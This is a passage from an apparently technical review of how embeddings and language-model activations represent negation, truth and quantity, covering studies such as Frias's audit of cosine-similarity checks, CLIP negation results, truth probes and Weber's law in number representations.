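If δ/σ is 0.05, the direction of a single push correctly indicates the type of curator only about 52% of the time. After 8,000 images, the combined push is about 4.5 times its random variation, which is large enough to show clearly. Kim and colleagues have not identified what carries the preference, so this may not be the mechanism. When they chose versions at random but kept the same number at each compression level, the effect nearly vanished in Qwen3-VL, so compression levels alone do not explain it.

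The choice of probe may also matter, because CLIP embeddings may not contain the difference that affects a student. In all the successful experiments, the curators and students started from the same base model, and none of the four experiments with students from a different base model met the criterion. The signal may therefore be detectable mainly by models with the same starting weights. If so, a probe on the student's own representations might do better than one on CLIP's.

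All eight versions of a photograph show the same thing, so the curators are very mildly over-sensitive when they prefer one over another. A perturbation test on any single pair would probably show a change in their response that is negligible for one picture. The experiment shows that a change this small can still affect a model when training repeats it across thousands of pictures.

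## One changed word in a sentence

Changing or adding a single word can reverse what a sentence claims. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" cannot both be true of the same horse. Yet many systems that search documents by meaning give the two sentences nearly the same vector.

### How a sentence becomes one vector

A sentence encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers then compute a vector for each token that also depends on the tokens around it. To obtain one embedding for the whole sentence, many encoders average these vectors:

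e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the token vectors. Other encoders use the vector of one special token instead. Most encoders then scale e to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two sentences is their inner product, u · v in the cosine formula.

Averaging accounts for much of the similarity between a sentence and its negation. Suppose, as a simplification, that every word had a fixed vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Adding one new word to a sentence of n different words would then give

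cos = √(n / (n + 1))

For the four words of "The horse is white", that is 0.89. For a sentence of 40 words, it is 0.99. A real encoder can do better, because "not" also changes the vectors of the words around it, but training does little to encourage this. Encoders typically learn to place matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, closer together than texts that do not match. As with CLIP's captions, the topic is usually enough to find the match.

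Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured the effect of negation in eight widely used encoders. Cao used sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated, expressed here on a scale from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to its partner. The negation was closer in 99.3% of cases when people had rated the partner below 0.2, in 51.6% when they had rated it between 0.6 and 0.8, and in about 23% when they had rated it above 0.8. The encoders therefore treated a negated sentence much like one that people consider roughly equivalent to the original.

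Whether this is an error depends on the task. A passage saying that the horse is not white is a good search result for a question about the horse's colour, but a fact-checking program is wrong to treat it as support for the claim that the horse is white. Cao notes that the rating scale mostly measures shared topic and does not account for negation.

One of Cao's examples is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated its similarity to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. With the encoder gte-base, the original had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the paraphrase and 0.94 to a negated version. None of the nine encoders compared placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the negated version. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word example saying that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available"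 gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while a negated version scored 0.98.

### Five controlled edits

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of changing a sentence's meaning, including negation. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of the graph and generates a new sentence from the result. The program keeps the new sentence only if a classifier is more than 90% confident that it and the original contradict each other.

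The researchers call the edited sentence a foil. They tested whether an encoder places a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its foil. The table gives the share of failures across 29 encoders, with examples based on "The big tiger bites the snake".

| Edit | Example of a foil | Foil at least as close as the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "The small tiger bites the snake" | 31.0% |
| Negation | "The big tiger does not bite the snake" | 29.2% |
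| Role swap | "The snake bites the big tiger" | 20.8% |
| Underspecification (removing a detail) | "The big tiger bites" | 10.3% |
| Hypernym (a more general word) | "The big tiger bites the animal" | 8.7% |

Two people checked 200 of the foils and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. They also judged 34% to 45% of the foils less fluent than the originals, which may have made some easier to distinguish.

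The low failure rates for the last two edits do not show that encoders are good at detecting lost detail. If a tiger bites a snake, it also bites an animal, so the example in the table does not contradict the original and the filter should discard it. Only unusual cases pass the filter, such as changing "Penguins can't fly" to "Birds can't fly", which makes a true sentence false.

Encoders that scored well on general benchmarks did not always score well on this test. Their ranks on the test had a correlation of 0.54 with their ranks on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tasks. The small model that led MTEB at the time came about 20th of 29.

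The choice of paraphrases also had a large effect. Li and colleagues used two collections, one whose paraphrases shared most of their words with the original (an average word similarity of 0.9) and one whose paraphrases shared far fewer (0.4). The combined score of an encoder called LaBSE fell from 0.97 on the first collection to 0.54 on the second, although the program applied the same kinds of edit to both. LaBSE may have been responding to how much the wording changed rather than whether the meaning did.

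### Matching the size of the edit

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested this possibility directly. The audit, published in August 2026, concerns a common kind of software check that accepts two texts as equivalent if their cosine similarity exceeds a fixed value. Frias measured shared wording by *token overlap*:

overlap = (number of different tokens in both texts) / (number of different tokens in either text)

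The overlap is easy to calculate by hand. One of Frias's sentences, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", has 11 words. Reversing it to "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" keeps nine of them. The two sentences contain 13 different words, so the overlap is 9/13, or 0.69. A faithful restatement might be "Do not give the investigational medicine to people complaining of a tight chest". It shares only "the" and "chest" with the original, out of 22 different words, for an overlap of 0.09.

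This imbalance is typical because people can reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they usually replace nearly everything to restate it. In Frias's material, the average overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for restatements. The audit compared the two kinds of edit for 20 original sentences in nine encoder configurations. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3.

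Frias briefly treated this as a main finding, then recognised that the comparison was unfair because the restatement was a much larger edit. A fair comparison needs reversals and restatements at the same level of overlap. Frias therefore used four versions of each original sentence, as in these invented examples for the drug instruction:

| | Most words kept | Most words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | "Withhold the trial medicine from any participant who reports chest tightness" | "Do not give the investigational medicine to people complaining of a tight chest" |
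| Opposite instruction | "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness" | "Give the investigational medicine to people complaining of a tight chest" |

In the left column, both versions have an overlap of 9/13 with the original, so "Withhold the trial medicine" is a matched control for "Administer the study drug". Frias compared average movements within each column for nine configurations, two sets of sentences and two levels of overlap, which gave 36 comparisons. In 29 of them, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement did.

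Older measurements show the same change of direction. For *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) had a language model write sentences around 1,200 words and then vary them. They measured the angle between the embeddings of each original and its variant. In SBERT, a widely used sentence encoder, an antonym moved the embedding by 27.2 degrees on average, and a full paraphrase by 42.6. With the paraphrase as the control, the ratio R is

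27.2 / 42.6 = 0.64

which suggests that SBERT is insensitive to the opposite meaning. But an antonym replaces one word, and so does a synonym, which moved the embedding by 18.1 degrees. With this matched control,

27.2 / 18.1 = 1.50

The antonym has the same effect in both calculations, but the conclusion is reversed in all seven models. The three models not in the table have ratios between the extremes given here.

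| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Paraphrase | R, unmatched (antonym / paraphrase) | R, matched (antonym / synonym) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.1° | 27.2° | 42.6° | 0.64 | 1.50 |
| SimCSE | 9.4° | 21.0° | 26.2° | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| LLaMA3 | 12.4° | 17.0° | 27.2° | 0.63 | 1.37 |
| OpenELM | 8.6° | 9.9° | 20.1° | 0.49 | 1.15 |

Mahajan and colleagues had expected larger angles for antonyms and suggested that the models might have failed to detect the change because the sentences shared so many words. They did not calculate these ratios. The ratios are a rougher guide than Frias's comparisons because they come from average angles over different sentences, while Frias compared versions of the same sentence.

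Negation adds a word instead of replacing one, so a synonym is a poor control for it. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) describes a closer match for English and Dutch, in which "not" is inserted in one copy of a sentence and an article such as "the" is inserted at the same place in another. Both edits add one token. But the article can go in front of any word, which produces strings such as "The horse the is white". This odd wording may itself move the embedding and so lower R.

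Translation can also remove the imbalance. *ALEE* (2026) applies Sentence Smith's method to the English half of a translated pair, then tests whether the foreign sentence is closer to the original English or to the foil. Both English versions share about equally few words with the foreign sentence, so word overlap does little to distinguish them.

### Is a fixed threshold safe?

The audit shows that a reversal can move embeddings less than a restatement does without this proving that embeddings fail to register reversal. It also makes Cao's percentages weaker evidence about the encoders, because the partner sentences usually changed more words than the negation did. But the practical failure remains, because a deployed check receives texts that are not matched for word overlap.

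Frias used the AUROC to measure how well cosine similarity separates the two kinds of pair. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the order is always wrong. When reversals kept most words and restatements replaced them, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests and at most 0.04 in the rest. When word overlap was balanced, the same encoders scored between 0.44 and 0.82. The two best, bge and mxbai, reached 0.79 to 0.90 when both kinds of edit kept most of the words, so a single vector can carry a good deal of information about reversal.

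A fixed threshold still fails with these better encoders. The best threshold for pairs that share most of their words differed by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity from the best threshold for pairs that share few, so any single value is wrong for many pairs. Frias tried five thresholds from existing software or its documentation, and averaged the share of faithful pairs accepted with the share of reversals rejected. A check that accepts everything would score 50%. The median result was 52.5% and the best was 70%.

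Frias also audited a check in actual use that was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It accepted any rewrite with a cosine similarity above 0.60. All 56 rewrites that broke the meaning scored at least 0.83, so it caught none. "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96 against "Withhold the study drug". A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because even one tuned on the test data scored no more than 58%. The encoder did even worse when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed than it did on negation.

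Including overlap in the decision did not reliably fix the problem that overlap causes. Frias used the sentences balanced for overlap to fit a formula that combined overlap with cosine similarity, then tested it on the two sets of rewrites used to test the deployed check. It scored 75% on the first set but 53% on the second, which came from a separate writing session. The relation between wording and meaning had changed from one set to the other. Switching to a better encoder also failed, as did using a classifier trained to detect contradictions.

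Each combination of meaning and overlap had only ten pairs, all generated by one model and labelled by one annotator. The sentences were short software and clinical instructions, and language-model agents, not independent people, reviewed the main claims. The exact scores may not carry over to other texts. Regardless of those scores, researchers need to match edit size, including when they reword true and false statements to test language models.

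### "Not" in the embedding and in the score

An encoder can represent a negation even when the similarity score doesn't reflect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) examined this in CLIP, which ranks images by their similarity to a text embedding. CLIP ranked photographs in nearly the same order for queries such as "a dog" and "no dog", with a correlation of 0.94.

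For "no dog", a photograph without a dog should score higher than one with a dog. Across categories, CLIP got this order right in only 11.2% of cases. CLIP is good at detecting objects, and reversing its ranking for the object gave the right order in 88.7% of cases. A model that ignored the word "no" would therefore get the order right in about 11.3% of cases, almost exactly CLIP's result.

The text embeddings nevertheless changed. To isolate the effect of "not", the researchers subtracted one embedding from another:

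Δ = t("not X") − t("X")

The difference was about 31% as long as an embedding. Its direction was fairly consistent across objects, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.62. When used alone to rank images, the difference placed a photograph without the object ahead of one with the object 70% of the time. So CLIP's text encoder does represent "not", and the direction is roughly right.

The inner product shows why this has so little effect. If v is the embedding of an image,

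v · t("not X") = v · t("X") + v · Δ

The first term is the ordinary score for X, which is higher when the object is present. The second term is lower when the object is present, but only by 0.025 on average, too little to outweigh the first. Because the two terms are added, the encoder's strong evidence that a dog is in the picture raises the score for "not a dog".

Alshehri and colleagues separated each query's embedding into a part explained by the objects it names and a remainder, then multiplied the remainder to strengthen it. Accuracy on negation rose from 12% to about 66%. Strengthening the remainder could not help with "neither A nor B", because there it favoured images that contained the objects. The remainder ranked images correctly 65% of the time for "not a dog" but only 53% of the time for "no dog", which is close to chance. The claim that negation is present but unused is therefore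 well supported for "not", less well supported for "no" and wrong for "neither … nor".

Five versions of CLIP with additional training, most of it aimed at negation, still scored only between 9.3% and 19.0% on the "no X" test. The remedy that worked leaves the encoder unchanged and handles the logic separately. A language model splits the query into objects and operators, CLIP estimates the probability p that each object is present, and the program replaces p with 1 − p for excluded objects. A final step combines the result with CLIP's ordinary score. On a test of five logical operators, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 85.5%, with almost no loss in ordinary image search. The method depends on detecting the objects, and accuracy was 76% where detection was poor.

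Text encoders also seem to contain information about negation that cosine similarity underuses. Cao left the encoders unchanged and gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations. Weights learned from 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 73.7% on a harder test, where an encoder must choose among three sentences that combine negations and antonyms. On the simpler negated pairs, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about 0.01. A system can avoid that drop by keeping the unweighted embedding for other tasks.

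### The cost of greater sensitivity

Retraining the encoder itself can do much more harm. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (April 2026), Ralev, Baral and colleagues trained two versions of each of four encoders. One version learned from questions and matching passages. The other also learned to move a sentence's embedding away from that of a near-copy with a negation, a changed word order or a reversed spatial relation. These extra examples made up 19% of its training set.

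They then tested both versions on search tasks that neither had trained on. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Encoder | Ordinary training | With near-copies added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

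The encoders became better at distinguishing sentences from their negated or spatially reversed versions, but improved less clearly on changes such as from "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog".

An invented example shows how sensitivity and search can compete. Suppose that an embedding of length 1 has a part for topic, with squared length 1 − b, and one further number for affirmation or negation, with square b. Negating a sentence flips the sign of that number, so the similarity between a sentence and its negation is

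(1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b

Now take an affirmative query and two passages. One is relevant but negative, and its topic part has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the query's. The other is affirmative but on an unrelated topic. Their similarities to the query are

relevant passage: 0.8(1 − b) − b

unrelated passage: b

If b is 0.05, a sentence and its negation have a similarity of 0.90, which makes them hard to separate. Search works well, because the relevant passage scores 0.71 and the unrelated one 0.05. Raising b to 0.3 lowers the similarity between a sentence and its negation to 0.40, but the relevant passage now scores 0.26 and the unrelated one 0.30, so the search returns the wrong passage. This happens because the inner product adds agreement on topic and on negation into one number, and the vector has a fixed length, so giving more weight to negation leaves less for topic.

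The example assumes that all topics share one direction for negation. If each topic had its own direction, the unrelated passage would gain nothing from being affirmative, but the relevant passage would still lose most of its lead.

Word order creates a different difficulty. Ralev and colleagues draw on a proof by Kang and colleagues that, in an idealised space of this kind, keeping a phrase close to each of its parts makes its embedding approximately the scaled sum of theirs. A sum does not depend on order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get approximately the same embedding. The argument implies that a fixed margin will always fail on some near-copies. It does not establish how many, and the results for bge and mxbai show that an encoder can still separate many reversals.

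The experiment also doesn't prove that this geometry caused the whole loss in search quality. The extra training examples trained the encoder to move each starting sentence closer to an exact copy of itself, which teaches it nothing about matching different wordings. A third version, trained on the same copies but with unrelated sentences to push away, would have shown how much of the loss came from using copies. The 40% drop occurred in only one encoder.

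The remedy that Ralev and colleagues propose is to use cosine similarity only to find 100 candidates, then check each one with a second program that compares individual tokens. For token vectors qᵢ in the query and cⱼ in the candidate, it starts from a grid of similarities:

Mᵢⱼ = cos(qᵢ, cⱼ)

A standard method called MaxSim finds the best match for each query token and averages the scores. This improved search but failed to reject near-copies. Every word of "the dog bit the man" has a good match in "the man bit the dog", so the average stays high. A small transformer that takes the whole grid of token matches as input can learn from where the matches fall as well as how strong they are. When the researchers trained it together with the encoder, it gave near-copies much lower scores and also improved search.

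The near-copy test contained no paraphrases, so a checker that gave every pair a low score would have done well on it. The search results make it unlikely that the checker does this, but they do not measure how often it rejects a faithful restatement. The test sentences also came from the same collection as the training examples. In Frias's audit, the contradiction classifier's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.53 on separately written texts, and the new checker has not yet been tested on such texts.

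## True statements and quantities in language models

A sentence encoder produces only a vector, but a language model also answers questions, so researchers can compare the distinctions in its activations with those in its answers. Questions about whether a statement is true or which of two quantities is larger suit this comparison because their answers are easy to check.

### Reading truth from activations

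A truth probe usually takes the activations for the last token of a statement. A linear probe turns them into a score,

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations. Training sets w and b so that true statements score high and false ones low. The vector w is a direction in the representation space, which researchers often call a truth direction.

They usually report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is called AUROC in Frias's audit of embeddings. Here it is the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true statement scores higher. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

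In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that truth directions found on one set of statements also work on others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier that uses only the wording of the statements. Both methods learned from statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then judged translations from Spanish to English. The wording classifier was right 49% of the time and probes on models with 13 and 70 billion weights were right 97%, so wording alone cannot explain the probes' accuracy.

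Other transfers failed. On the smaller model, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly, which is too far below chance to be random error. The probe may have learned to detect whether the first number is bigger, which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than" statement false. Training on both kinds of statement removes this shortcut.

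### The same statement in less familiar text

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether true and false statements stay separable as the text becomes less like a model's training data. They used ten models from four families (OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and four datasets. One dataset contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three pair questions from the benchmarks MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA with right or wrong answers.

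Two of their methods read activations, one with a linear probe and the other with a small neural network. The third, P(True), uses the model's output. It shows the model six examples, asks whether a statement is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. The researchers altered the statements in five ways:

- They added between one and five typing errors.
- They inserted stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters.
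- They rearranged clauses in the manner of the film character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have".
- They translated the statements into French and Spanish by machine.
- They negated them, which makes true statements false and false ones true.

To measure how unfamiliar the result was, they used *perplexity*. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

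A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One OLMo model, whose training text is public, had lower perplexity on statements whose phrases occurred more often in that text (a correlation of −0.69).

On the simple statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B before any edits. The AUC then fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of that decline for the neural-network probe, where a more negative number means a faster fall.

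| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

These slopes allow comparisons between models but do not convert into points of AUC. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with a single predictor cannot go below −1, so they must be on another scale. Several of the Gemma models' slopes are close to zero, which fits poorly with the conclusion that separability falls in every family. A flat slope can mean that separation is stable or that the AUC started too low to fall much. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC was already only 0.59 on the original statements.

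Unfamiliarity does not explain every result. Translation barely raised perplexity but lowered the AUC more than its perplexity would predict. Negation lowered the AUC of P(True) but changed neither perplexity nor the AUC of the activation-based probes, even though sentence encoders often place a sentence close to its negation. The separation was no more stable for MMLU questions the model had answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −0.67 on those questions and −0.53 on the full set.

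Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the statements, so the decline cannot come from applying an old probe to new text. They conclude that the representations themselves are brittle. But their probes read only the last token of each statement, at the layer that worked best for the original statements, so they could miss a distinction that had moved to another layer or an earlier token. P(True) also declined, and it depends on neither that layer nor that token, which suggests that the probe's position is not the whole explanation. Some edits may also have failed to keep the meaning, since a typing error in a city's name can make it unclear which city the statement is about.

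### Statements that are neither true nor false

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that the usual probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, which leaves no place for statements the model has no information about. The second is that the labels people assign match what the model has learned. The third is that the last token carries the signal for truth. The statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until "Latvia" appears, and a model need not carry the result forward to the full stop.

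Their probe, sAwMIL, receives every token of a statement. It first finds the tokens that best separate one class from the rest, then keeps only high-scoring tokens from the part that completes the claim, here "Latvia", and trains a second classifier on those. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one such probe each for true, false and neither, and converted their adjusted scores z into probabilities:

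p(true) = e^(z_true) / (e^(z_true) + e^(z_false) + e^(z_neither))

Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to set how many labels the probe returns for each statement, so that they include the correct one for a chosen proportion of statements. Two labels instead of one indicate uncertainty.

They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion weights on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the third class, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Older probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false. sAwMIL did better, and it transferred best when trained on one topic and tested on another. An ordinary three-class classifier did about as well as sAwMIL on the topic it was trained on, but only when it read just the last token. Much of the improvement on familiar topics may therefore come from training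 with a third class, which the older probes did not have.

The invented names are also a weakness, because a probe could recognise "neither" statements by their unfamiliar words without detecting anything about truth. This also affects the study's finding that the directions for true and false are not exact opposites. Each probe must also separate its class from the "neither" statements, so both directions may tilt away from the model's representation of unfamiliar names.

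To test whether the directions affect what a model writes, the researchers stopped it after "The city of Riga is in" and shifted its activations along each probe's direction. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL and 0.16 for the method used by Marks and Tegmark. A third probe reached 0.41 although it transferred poorly between topics, so a direction can influence the output without reliably indicating truth.

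### Is the model or the probe at fault?

sAwMIL's better transfer does not refute the finding of brittle representations. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad moved a probe between topics whose sentences had much the same form, while Haller and colleagues distorted the form and retrained the probe. Nobody in either study tried sAwMIL on misspelt or translated statements.

Fitting a separate probe to each wording, and also testing each probe on the other wordings, helps to separate the two explanations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports both tests for a related distinction, the direction of cause and effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes fitted separately to each of five wordings of 80 questions were right at least 95% of the time. A probe fitted to one wording and applied to the others was right only 67% of the time on average. The model therefore represented the distinction in all five wordings, but not along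 the same direction. Its yes-or-no answers were at least 26 percentage points less accurate than the probes fitted to each wording.

When a probe does worse on reworded inputs, refitting it can show that the information is still there. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested only a fixed direction, in models given further training on wrong answers. The direction's AUC fell from nearly 1 on the original questions to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases, even when the paraphrases only substituted words. That direction therefore can't serve as a general detector of dishonesty, but a new probe might still succeed. A fixed probe can still work well after milder changes. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers kept an AUC of 0.93 on unseen questions when the answers began with phrases such as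 "To be precise".

Changing the probe's labels instead of the text gives even less evidence about the model. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, retrained probes with made-up statements labelled as true, then counted how many genuinely true statements the probes no longer classified as true. The model's activations stayed the same, so any change came from the probe. In a second experiment, they placed 100 made-up statements before each question, which does change the activations. Models then often rejected more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. Statements with invented names generally had a larger effect than familiar fiction, such as a claim about Bikini Bottom's location.

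Both explanations therefore have support. Modest rewording can make a fixed probe fail even when a new probe can still separate true statements from false ones. Under heavier distortion, new probes also separate them less well, at least in the layer and token that Haller and colleagues read. Anyone monitoring a model with a single truth direction faces both problems, because refitting requires labelled statements in every new style.

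### Weber's law

Truth has no intermediate steps, but quantities can differ by as little as a researcher likes. *Weber's law*, from nineteenth-century research on the senses, states that the just-noticeable difference, the threshold used earlier for images, grows in proportion to the quantity:

ΔS / S = k

S is the starting quantity, ΔS is the just-noticeable difference, and the constant k is the *Weber fraction*. With a Weber fraction of 0.20, an observer can just distinguish 12 dots from 10, but needs 120 to notice a difference from 100. The observer doesn't notice a change from 100 to 110, although it adds five times as many dots as the change from 10 to 12.

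A representation that spaces numbers by their logarithms would produce this pattern if random variation is the same everywhere. The distance between 10 and 12 is then log 12 − log 10 = 0.18, and the distance between 100 and 120 is also 0.18, because distance depends only on the ratio of the two numbers.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for this spacing in language models and compared it with how well they judge quantities. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both trained to follow instructions. Cacioli placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in short sentences, recorded the activations at each layer, and checked whether the distances between them fitted

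linear spacing: d = a + b |n₁ − n₂|

or logarithmic spacing: d = a + b |log n₁ − log n₂|

where a and b are fitted constants. In Llama, the rank correlation with logarithmic spacing was 0.93 to 0.96 in the best layers, against 0.51 to 0.69 with linear spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better for durations and distances, in both models and in all 16 of the later layers.

A possible cause is that small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number n was roughly proportional to 1/n^0.77. A system that has to represent such numbers efficiently should give more room to the small ones. Cacioli did not train models on text with different number frequencies, so this explanation remains untested.

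### Similar spacing, different success

For the comparison task, Cacioli asked models which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results next to the spacing, and includes Qwen2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, and the version of Llama not yet trained to follow instructions.

| Model and quantity | Rank correlation with logarithmic spacing | Correct comparisons |
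|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, numbers | up to 0.79 before the last layer | 83.9% |
| Llama 3, numbers | 0.93–0.96 in the best layers | 78.5% |
| Mistral, numbers | at least 0.68 | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 without instruction training, numbers | 0.95 | 50.0% |
| Llama 3, distances | at least 0.68 | 49.7% |
| Llama 3, durations | at least 0.68 | 47.9% |

Qwen's spacing of numbers was less closely logarithmic than Llama's, but Qwen was the most accurate at comparing numbers. The two versions of Llama had almost the same spacing, yet one compared numbers no better than chance, apparently because it could not follow the instruction. Llama's and Qwen's accuracy depended on the ratio between the two numbers, as Weber's law predicts, while Mistral's depended more on the difference between them than on their ratio.

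The estimated Weber fractions were 0.18 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.53 for Mistral, compared with 0.10 to 0.25 in people. The Qwen and Llama estimates fall within the human range, but their 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen and from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama. The estimates are corrected for a tendency to favour one answer position. Without this correction, the common 75% criterion would give Llama a Weber fraction of about 0.05 instead of 0.20, because it was already right 75.2% of the time when the quantities differed by 5%.

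Cacioli then tested whether the models separate small numbers more finely than large ones. The results matched the prediction for numbers in Llama and for durations in both main models, but not for numbers in Mistral or Qwen, or for distances. The measure is doubtful because Cacioli defines precision as 1 divided by the distance between neighbouring numbers, yet predicts that it falls as numbers grow. With logarithmic spacing and equal steps, that distance shrinks as numbers grow, so precision, as defined, should rise.

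The last experiment changed the activations directly. Cacioli fitted a direction that predicts the logarithm of a number, moved the activations along it while the model compared two quantities, and recorded the change in the probability of its answer. As a control, Cacioli also moved the activations in random directions. In Llama's layer 5, where the spacing was less clearly logarithmic, the fitted direction had 4.1 times the effect of a random one. In layer 23, where the logarithmic fit was best, the ratio was only 1.2. The model may already have compared the numbers by layer 23, so that changing their size has no further influence. The ratios differed much less in Mistral, at 2.9 in the earlier layer and 2.3 in the later one.

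### How far to trust one study

Cacioli published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data and reports which hypotheses failed, which makes the study more credible. Of the three main hypotheses, only logarithmic spacing held up in both models. But the study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and some of its figures conflict. Mistral's accuracy at comparing ordinary digits is 50.0% in one place and 99.4% in another, and the effect of the chosen direction in Llama's layer 23 is 0.001 in a table and 0.011 in the text. The direction is also uncertain, because 26 numbers are far too few to determine a vector with 4,096 entries.

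The failure on durations and distances is also hard to interpret. Cacioli mixed units, so a model had to convert "1 year" and "200 days" before comparing them. Cacioli found that the models represented equal durations in different units less similarly than different durations in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but did not. The apparent logarithmic spacing of durations may partly reflect the units, since durations given in seconds are usually shorter than those given in hours.

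Other studies broadly agree on the spacing of numbers, but their results are less uniform. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found roughly logarithmic or even stronger compression in six models along the direction in which activations varied most, though in one model the numbers were barely in order along that direction. Spacing was more even along directions chosen to best predict the numbers. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found that representations of the digits 1 to 9 were less similar the more the digits differed in value. But when a version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics processed "greater than" sentences, it represented small digits further apart than large digits with the same difference in value. It did not do so for "smaller than" sentences.

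*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) provides stronger independent evidence of the gap between activations and answers. Models had to pick the larger of two numbers, one of them in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Linear probes on seven small models were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, while the models' answers were right 50% to 70% of the time. For an older Mistral model, the probe was right 96.4% of the time and the answers exactly 50%, because the model nearly always chose the second number. The models made no errors when both numbers used the same notation, which suggests that Cacioli's 50% for Mistral on ordinary digits came from the prompt or the version of Mistral used.

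The same experiment shows that a model can represent a comparison more precisely than the two magnitudes it seems to depend on. When Yuchi and colleagues estimated each number separately from its activations and compared the estimates, accuracy was at chance for numbers that differed by less than about 15%. A probe trained to read the result of the comparison from activations at the end of the question did much better in four of the seven models. Measuring the distance between the activations for "570" and "580" could therefore miss a distinction that appears only when the model is asked to compare them.

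Probes had an advantage over the models' answers, however, because they learned from labelled comparisons while the models saw only one example in the prompt. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the task, the average accuracy of the models' answers rose from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' 96%. When they also trained the activations to support a probe, average answer accuracy reached 95%, though one model did slightly worse. Before this training, models whose first three layers gave better probe results also answered more accurately, which fits Cacioli's finding that early layers matter for comparison.

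## Regions of activation within which a language model's output barely changes

A probe can find a distinction in a language model's activations that the model's answers do not reflect. One possible reason is that a shift in the activations has almost no effect on the output until it reaches a certain size, and then changes the output abruptly. Researchers test this by altering the activations directly and measuring the effect on later layers.

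### Moving from one prompt to another

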